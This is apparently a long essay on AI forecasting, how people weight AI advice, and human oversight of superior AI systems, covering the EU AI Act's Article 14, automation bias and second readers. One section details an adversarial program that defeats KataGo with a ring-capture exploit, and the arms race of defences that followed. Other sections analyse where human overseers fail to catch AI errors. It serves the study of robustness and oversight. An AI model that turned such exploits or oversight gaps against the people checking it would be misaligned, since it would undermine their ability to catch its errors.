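Some people in the field have changed their minds quickly. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close. By then bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus competition open to everyone. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has seen more of these systems than most forecasters and has more reason to think well of them.

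### Forecasting with an assistant

People may accept that AI forecasts well without using its forecasts well. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on how well people use them. In November 2023, the researchers asked online participants to predict six numbers for the end of the year, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. The final sample was 991 people.

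Everyone had a chatbot open while they worked. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a much weaker model, told not to make forecasts. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth and put the errors for the six questions on a common scale.

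| Assistant | Average error, all questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error using group medians, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, bad instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the deliberately poor one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is odd, because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

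One question, about the total computing speed of Bitcoin's network, explains part of the result. Many people seem to have confused this speed with the price of a bitcoin. The poor assistant tended to suggest much larger numbers, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, but their reason is convincing.

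The last column suggests why even the poor assistant helped. In the control group the typical error was small but the average error was large, so some people must have guessed wildly. Even a bad forecast gives such people a number of roughly the right size. But the assistant also made the median worse by pulling the typical answer away from the truth. Mistakes that everyone takes from the same assistant don't cancel out in a crowd, as independent mistakes tend to.

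Skilled forecasters gained as much as unskilled ones, but the experiment was a weak test of this. "Skilled" meant scoring in the top half of the sample on a short preliminary quiz, which included only three yes/no events. The quiz hardly predicted who would do well on the main questions, so the two groups may not have differed much in skill. The margin of error is also wide enough that the skilled group could have gained only about half as much. The results are also little evidence about superforecasters, who don't need help finding the right order of magnitude.

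The control group used a weaker model that was also not allowed to give forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the forecasts themselves. It is also impossible to calculate how much weight people gave the chatbot's advice, because nobody recorded a forecast before opening it.

### How far people move toward the number

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. The average weight of advice, meaning the share of the distance they moved toward the recommendation, was 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 for a "personal" AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These are higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 usual in advice experiments, but on average participants still stayed closer to their own first forecast than to the advice.

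A second calculation, which counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, gives the enterprise AI a weight of 0.65. People therefore apparently moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when they disagreed with it most. That is sensible for someone who has little idea of the answer, because a large gap then usually means the first guess was bad, but it would be a mistake for an expert who rightly finds the AI's number absurd.

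When participants saw both AIs' recommendations, their final forecasts gave an average weight of 35% to their own first forecast, 37% to the enterprise AI's and 28% to the personal AI's. The weight on their own forecast, calculated the same way, was also 35% when they saw only the enterprise AI's. Adding the personal AI therefore reduced the weight they gave the enterprise AI, but not the weight they gave themselves. Whether that was right depends on how different the two AIs' errors were, which is hard for a user to know if similar models produced both recommendations.

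Labelling advice as human or AI seems to make little difference to how people use it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses data from an earlier experiment in which lay people received identical advice under one label or the other, and finds that they updated in much the same way. Himmelstein (2022), in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, likewise found no difference between advice from experts, algorithms and a mixture of the two. People revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. They said they preferred the mixture. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, also found that the source people prefer poorly predicts how they use its advice.

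Most of this evidence comes from lay people. The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave advice less weight than lay people did, so results from online volunteers may overstate how receptive experts are. A similar experiment with superforecasters and a current AI system would be easy to run and more informative than any of these studies.

### Weather forecasters and computer guidance

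Weather forecasters have worked with machines for much longer, and they learn within days whether their forecasts were right. Since the 1970s, statistical programs have turned computer simulations of the atmosphere into local forecasts of temperature and rain, which human forecasters then edit.

In 1977 Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters could gradually stop practising meteorology and just pass on what the computer produced.

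The value of forecasters' edits depends heavily on the quality of the guidance. In 2005 Jeff Baars and Clifford Mass compared a year of human forecasts for 29 American locations with statistical guidance from several models. A simple average of the guidance matched or beat the human forecasters almost everywhere. The forecasters did best on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

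David Novak and colleagues at the US Weather Prediction Center reported in 2014 on two decades of their own forecasts. Forecasters' next-day predictions of heavy rain were 20% to 40% better than those of two American models, but only 5% to 15% better than those of the more accurate European model. The forecasters did not beat the best guidance then available, which combined many simulations and corrected them for known biases. But they improved standard temperature guidance a lot when they changed it by 8°F or more. They had apparently learned to make large changes only with good reason, whereas radiologists found it very difficult to override selectively.

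This doesn't settle whether Snellman was right about skill. A forecaster who copies the guidance gets the guidance's score, so a passive forecaster with a good model looks better than an active one with a mediocre model. To find out what forecasters contribute, a weather service has to score their changes to the guidance, and it could only learn how well they forecast alone by taking the guidance away.

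The guidance increasingly comes from AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving physics equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put such a model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its conventional one. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December with several, including a system that combines AI and conventional simulations. NOAA reported that its first AI version predicted the paths of tropical storms better but their intensity worse. Such comparisons are especially useful to forecasters who have to decide which model to trust for each part of a forecast.

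### Forecasting AI itself

Superforecasters' success on other subjects has not carried over to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July.

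The experts' own forecasts about mathematics were poor. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. That summer, top forecasters, both human and AI, had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem within the year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). A 5% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.90.

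Superforecasters' misses on revenue, benchmark scores and mathematical results should not be counted as separate evidence against them. All three depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who gets the speed wrong will miss on all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered a wider range of subjects. It scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

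Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the superforecasters' median prediction was that AI would beat their benchmark score by 2028. AI probably matched them five months after the survey was published.

AI forecasters have made the same mistake about AI progress, so a superforecaster who consulted one would mostly have seen similar forecasts. Todd's forecasts improved after he noticed that he had been placing his estimates halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He had stopped doing this by the end of 2025, which was possible only because the questions resolved within months. This evidence is one person's account of his own record.

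### What a record of scores can teach

Frequent scoring doesn't necessarily lead people to weight a machine's advice better. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that earlier studies conflict. When people predict from a set of facts about each case, they prefer an algorithm until they see outcomes, and then prefer human judgement. Studies in which people continue a series of past values have found the reverse. People chose between forecasts in one group of studies and revised their own after advice in the other, which may also explain the conflict.

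Forecasters' scores measure their accuracy, but not how well they used the machine's advice. To judge that, they need to record their own probability before seeing the machine's, and later compare the scores of their first forecast, the machine's forecast and their final one. If their final forecasts score worse than the machine's, their adjustments to the machine's forecasts are reducing accuracy.

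The comparison takes a lot of questions. Suppose the machine gives the true probability $p$ and the person is off by $\delta$. The machine's expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

unrelated questions. At $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives the figure of some 340 questions mentioned earlier. A weather forecaster who makes ten scored predictions a day gets through that many in five weeks, though one week's weather is hardly a set of unrelated events. A political forecaster with 50 resolved questions a year needs almost seven years.

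By then the record would describe a machine that nobody uses anymore. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found language models improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, more than the 0.01 lead expected in this example. Slow feedback therefore tends to make people give too little weight to an improving machine, even if they learn perfectly from their own experience. They would do better to use results pooled from many forecasters, as the benchmarks do, and to assume that the current system is somewhat better than its record.

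It is even harder to show who is better at forecasting rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and an expert says 2%, her expected score is only 0.0001 worse than that of a machine that says 1%. It would take about 1,600 such questions, including about 16 disasters, to show that the machine was better. There will be no such record for events like nuclear war, and accuracy on short-range questions is only indirect evidence of whom to believe.

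Many questions that matter to governments never resolve. For example, a forecast of a policy's effects can't be scored if nobody adopts the policy. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still think the systems are weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions. The Institute is now testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they like. This lets researchers see what happens after each change, but a forecaster that understands the game's rules may still misjudge a real economy.

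## Finding the faults of a system better than oneself

A record of scores can show that a machine forecasts better than a person, but not where the machine is likely to go badly wrong. Anyone who relies on a superhuman system needs to know both. A weaker judge may not be able to find the system's faults, because when the two disagree, the judge is usually wrong. In Go, people have found such faults with the help of another machine.

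### A bad Go program that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing itself, whereas the attacking program learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The attacking program started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

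The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which loses under the rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no calculation. The researchers blocked the trick and trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
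| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines before it moves. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a very good home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

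In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere when it should be rescuing it. For most of the game KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Unlike AlphaFold's confidence scores, which are usually low where its predictions are bad, KataGo's estimate gave no warning of the mistake.

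Nobody has fully explained the error. One plausible explanation is that the network estimates a group's empty neighbouring points by passing counts from stone to stone. This shortcut would work for nearly every group, but in a ring-shaped group the counts could travel all the way round and the network could add them again, so it would overestimate the group's safety.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, lost a game to KataGo despite receiving two stones.

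Although it took a machine to find the flaw, Pelrine's version of the attack also worked better against other programs. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which it had never trained against. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used the idea against several more programs.

### What professionals had noticed

Professionals could study with KataGo from 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before them. Someone may have seen KataGo misjudge a ring and thought little of it, but a professional who knew how to beat it reliably would have had good reason to make the method public.

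Players did know about other faults. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's collection of games, describes a complicated corner pattern called the flying dagger, which earlier programs misplayed. KataGo needed extra training on hand-made positions to handle it.

The difference is probably in how players study. They ask a program about moves they might want to play, so they notice a mistake in a corner pattern that comes up in real games, but the ring attack needs moves that a good player would reject at once. Such rings were presumably rare in KataGo's training for the same reason, since its opponent was as good as itself. Professionals also tend to avoid fights with KataGo, which makes them even less likely to discover that it can lose one so badly.

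### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started with such rings already on the board. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 65% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. Another won 56% against a network from May 2024 at 65,536 visits. A third exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

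The researchers then ran their own nine-round arms race, training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already met, but the final version still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker at 65,536 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 81% of its games to a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

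The third defence was a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. The same attack beat it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn which of its habits an opponent could exploit.

The defences helped somewhat. Attackers generally won less often when the defended program searched more, and some attackers needed more computing power to train. But KataGo still failed on new variants after training on many examples, whereas a novice will recognise rings of other shapes and sizes once a person has explained the danger.

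Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a newer KataGo network, so it is unclear whether the flaw remains in 2026. Shin's two wins in July don't settle this, because he won with a handicap and fairly conventional play. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the current version, because a version that beats the old attackers could still have the flaw.

### A hospital warning system that looked better than it was

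The Epic Sepsis Model, mentioned earlier, was far from superhuman, which makes it more worrying that its faults lasted so long. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to regularly score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

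This test gave an area under the curve of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would score. The developer, Epic Systems, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* put the average across three studies at 0.65, so Michigan's result was not unusual.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers identified sepsis by clinical criteria and excluded the model's scores from after doctors had intervened.

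*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the timing matters, with data from 77,582 hospital stays at the same centre.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
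| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than guessing, though having less data at that stage may partly explain the drop in performance. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model's score rises because it counts antibiotics as a warning sign. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, this looks like a successful prediction in the patient's file.

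The missed cases were even harder to notice. The original model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its successor at four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the new model would flag about 19% of stays and be right about 13% of the time. A doctor who sees only the alerts could hardly tell the two versions apart. But the old one missed 67% of sepsis cases and the new one would miss 40%, and a missed case produces no alert. (The studies define sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.)

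Sánchez says the model's accuracy decayed and nobody detected it in routine use. It seems right that nobody detected the problem, but the decay is doubtful, because the Michigan researchers trace the gap to how Epic originally defined sepsis. The discovery also hasn't reached everyone. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### Correct answers marked wrong

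Experts can also wrongly find fault with a system. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who supplied the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. At first the researchers thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

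Weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would easily spot, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, made subtler mistakes. In one case, it took its starting data from a relevant paper even though the question specified different data. So as models improve, they make fewer errors, and the remaining ones take more work to find.

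As a machine improves, a larger share of its apparent errors will turn out to be the judge's. Suppose the judge's reference answers are right 94% of the time, and the machine's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in those answers, with the two never giving the same wrong answer. A machine that is right 60% of the time will then be right in about 8% of its disagreements with the reference answers, while one that is right 98% of the time will be right in about 75% of them.

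*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found this pattern in six existing physics tests. Physicists reviewed answers that the tests had marked wrong. In the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 reviewed cases came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and only four from the model's errors. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although it equals the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

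On four of the six tests, the researchers reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed every time. This is an efficient way to find unfair marking, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a wrong reference answer. The researchers also dropped many faulty questions, so the original and corrected scores don't always cover the same questions. The corrected scores could therefore be somewhat too high.

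Experts may also defer to an AI too easily. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that people who wrote questions for another test often revised them, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. Some had already found their own mistakes while writing out the full solution. People who read medical images often adopt a machine's wrong suggestions, and a physicist could abandon a correct answer in the same way. It is safer to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing either answer.

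*From Small to Large* (2026) did something similar for medical exam questions, but with AI as the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question before judging the official answer, without seeing the tested models' answers. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend the official answer. On 94 questions, all 12 tested models had been marked wrong and at least eight had chosen the same alternative. For 59 of these, the reviewers rejected the official answer or found it outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. This suggests that an answer key is worth rechecking when many models disagree with it, but AI reviewers may share the other models' mistakes.

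### Why checking individual cases wasn't enough

Experts could have examined individual cases for years without finding these faults. In Go, someone had to search for positions that rarely arise. In the hospital, researchers needed thousands of outcomes, including those of patients who triggered no alert, and a record of when treatment began. In physics, someone had to work through the problem again.

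A careful inspector can miss a fault just because it is rare. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, someone who checks 1,000 random cases has only about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need to check about 30,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%, and they would still have to recognise the error. An attacker that steers towards the fault, however, can produce it in almost every game.

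A deliberate search for faults can make a system look safer than it is if the search is poor. During the nine-round arms race, three versions of KataGo seemed fairly resistant to the attackers trained against them, but the final attacker later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions had probably been no more robust than the last version, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

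## What human oversight of a superior system can achieve

A person who checks a superior system case by case will miss many of its errors. She will also reject some of its correct answers, so she can make the results worse even if she catches a lot of errors.

Suppose a system answers 10,000 cases and gets 95% right, and an overseer reviews each answer before anyone acts on it. She catches 250 of the system's 500 errors and corrects 200 of them. But she also wrongly overrides 5% of its 9,500 correct answers, which adds 475 errors. Accuracy therefore falls from 95% to 92.25%.

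In general, let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $d$ the share of its errors that the overseer catches, $c$ the share of those that she replaces correctly, and $f$ the share of right answers that she wrongly overrides. Their joint accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,d\,c$$

and she improves on the system only if

$$f < \frac{1-a}{a}\,d\,c$$

In the example, this limit is about 2.1%. The overseer is eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (40% against 5%), but still spoils more answers than they correct because the system gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

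The limit gets stricter as the system improves, even if she remains just as good at catching and correcting errors.

| System's accuracy | Highest rate of wrongful overrides at which she still helps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% |

Experts can be far from meeting these limits. In the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists chose the right category in 45.5% of cases where the suggestion was wrong, and a wrong category in 17.7% of cases where it was right. At those rates, they would improve only a system that was right less than 72% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure is 49%. Both groups would presumably override a system less often if they knew it was right 95% of the time, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

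### When some errors cost more

The overseer in the example corrects 200 errors and causes 475. She is still worth having if correcting an error prevents more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful override causes. If the system clears patients to go home and her overrides keep them in hospital overnight, she probably meets this condition easily, because a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary night in a ward. If her overrides send home patients whom the system would have kept in hospital, the same error rates could lead to deaths.

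The case for oversight is stronger still when the overseer only has to stop an action, not find a better one. Suppose one action in 10,000 would be catastrophic. An overseer who recognises half of these, and also stops 1% of harmless actions, prevents one catastrophe in every 20,000 actions and causes about 200 delays. This is worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than 200 times as bad as a delay. But it assumes that she would still recognise half of the catastrophic actions after watching thousands of harmless ones, which is doubtful.

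### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers often require human oversight without doing this calculation. The current text of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

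Making people aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when an AI gave them bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts the duty to raise awareness mainly on the companies that supply AI, and so deals poorly with causes of the bias that lie in a system's design and the setting where people use it. They also ask how anyone would enforce this duty, and suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

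Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include most medical devices that use AI. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff, so organisations now have to take measures that help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

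### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker who approved the decision instead of the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

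Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could use the algorithm.

Others share Green's worry, and it isn't limited to Europe. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that US policymakers are making human review their default safeguard without examining whether it works. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people regard oversight as a panacea.

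A defender of Article 14 could reply that the Act doesn't rely on the overseer alone, because the article is aimed particularly at risks that remain after companies have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. A defender could also cite overseers who improve on good systems, such as American weather forecasters. These forecasters quickly learn whether they were right, and they improved computer guidance on temperature when they made large changes to it. An official who can reverse a decision also gives the person affected someone to appeal to, even if the official rarely improves the average result.

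These replies don't answer Green's point about evidence. The weather service scored its forecasters' large changes, so it knows that they help. Article 14 will come close to what Green wants if regulators decide that "effectively" requires measuring how many errors overseers catch and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. If regulators accept a training course and a stop button as enough, Green's criticism applies in full.

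### Judging first

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to do this in an online experiment with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People with these restrictions accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Green considers this approach promising.

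In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

If a system is right 95% of the time, an overseer who simply disagreed with it more often would do harm. Suppose that judging each case before seeing the system's answer raised the share of errors she catches from 50% to 60%, and the share of right answers she overrides from 5% to 6%. In 10,000 cases, she would correct 40 more errors but override 95 more right answers. The change would help only if the share of right answers she overrides rose by less than about 0.4 points. A study that reports only how often people accepted wrong advice therefore can't show that a remedy works.

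Recording an overseer's first judgement is useful even if she isn't allowed to act on it, because it shows what she would have decided alone.

### Planted errors and audits

Overseers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues tested whether letting people see an automated aid fail during training would help. Among 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the aid, those who had seen it fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though this didn't remove the problem completely.

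In visual search experiments reported in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss many more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report a target, not because they become worse at seeing one. People missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. An employer might help overseers in the same way by planting errors in an AI's output. But if planted errors mainly make overseers readier to object, they will catch more errors and also wrongly override the AI more often. Whether that helps overall depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a wrongful override.

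Planted errors are probably more valuable as a measurement. With 100 of them, an employer can estimate an overseer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. To collect 100 real errors from a system that is right 95% of the time, the employer would need about 2,000 cases and the correct answer to every one. But people can plant only errors they have thought of. Nobody would have planted the ring-shaped groups that defeat KataGo before the attacking program found them. In a hospital, someone also has to remove each planted error before it affects a patient.

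An audit checks a random sample of finished cases, preferably by having an expert judge them without seeing the system's answer. It comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can reveal the system's error rate. The number of overrides alone can't, because, as Sánchez points out, an override rate near zero may mean that doctors accept everything uncritically, that the system is accurate, that the cases are simple, or that the software makes it hard to disagree.

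If an audit of $n$ random cases finds no errors, the true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. So 300 clean cases rule out an error rate above 1%, provided the auditor recognises errors on sight. They are very weak evidence against much rarer faults.

### Second readers

In European breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Two overseers could check an AI in a similar way, but the result depends on who can override it. The results below are for overseers like the one described at the start, assuming they make mistakes independently and still replace 80% of the errors they catch with the right answer.

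| Rule | Errors caught | Right answers wrongly overridden | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 50% | 5% | 92.25% |
| Either of two can override | 75% | 9.75% | 88.7% |
| Both must agree to override | 25% | 0.25% | 95.8% |

When both overseers must agree to overrule the system, they improve on it, because two independent people rarely object to the same right answer. But they also miss three-quarters of its errors, so the rule is a poor choice where one missed error could be a disaster.

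Article 14 takes the opposite approach for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block it. This makes sense if detaining the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border control, migration and asylum, which are presumably among the uses where a false match does the most harm.

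Second readers are often less independent than assumed in the table. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did than with those who had less. Nobody recorded when second readers looked at the first opinion, so this is indirect evidence that it influenced them.

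de Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found. With only 11 readers and no data on cancers diagnosed between screenings, they couldn't rule one out. They also cite earlier research in which readers who couldn't see each other's opinions found more cancers, but recalled more women for tests.

A modest loss of independence between overseers removes the benefit of requiring them to agree. If the second overseer sees her colleague's objections and supports 60% of the justified ones and 30% of the mistaken ones, joint accuracy is 94.8%, slightly below the system's 95%.

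### Handing over uncertain cases

An overseer could also review only the cases where the system is unsure. In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues simulated this with mammograms from German screening centres. The AI decided the 63% of examinations in which it was most confident and left the rest to the radiologist. Compared with the radiologist alone, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. The AI was slightly less accurate than the radiologists when it judged every case, so the gain came from dividing the work.

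The simulation used readings that radiologists had made in ordinary screening. They might read differently if they knew they were seeing only mammograms that the AI could not classify confidently. Even so, this is some of the better evidence for any of the remedies. It also fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists outperformed the AI on chest X-rays when its predictions were uncertain.

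Low confidence isn't a sufficient reason for a system to hand a case to an overseer who is less accurate overall. Suppose a system is right in 95% of all cases, but in only 70% of the tenth where its confidence is lowest. Handing over that tenth raises overall accuracy to 96% if the overseer is right in 80% of those cases, but lowers it to 94.5% if the overseer is right in only 65%. Handing over low-confidence cases also doesn't catch confident errors. KataGo, for example, would never have handed over a game during the ring attack, because it rated a win as almost certain.

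### Overseers who learned from the system

Training overseers on the system's own answers can make them more accurate but less able to catch its errors. Suppose an overseer working alone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the system gets 950 right, and their errors are independent. She would know the right answer in about 45 of the 50 cases the system gets wrong. After months of studying its output, she gets 930 right, but 40 of her 70 errors are now in the same cases as the system's, so she would know the right answer in only 10 of the 50 cases it gets wrong.

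There is experimental evidence that people pick up a machine's errors in this way. In 2023 Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers do a simulated medical classification task with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. The volunteers went on making the same mistakes after the help stopped. The task was artificial and brief, and a doctor with years of other experience would probably be harder to influence. But a trainee who learned from the system may have little other experience to draw on. Top experts can converge too. Professional Go players' openings became much more alike after they began to study with the same programs.

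The loss is hard to notice because most of the usual signs improve. The overseer scores better on tests, disagrees with the system less and works faster. To detect it, an employer would have to test her on cases the system got wrong and compare her results with those of people who had never used the system.

Overseers could keep more of their independence by learning from confirmed outcomes, such as biopsies, instead of from the system's answers. A hospital could also keep a few readers who don't train with the system, or give overseers evidence the system doesn't use. A second AI may not provide independence, since a model trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. All these measures have a drawback, because the system's answers are often the best teaching material available. It may be better to let most doctors learn from the system and keep a minority who don't.

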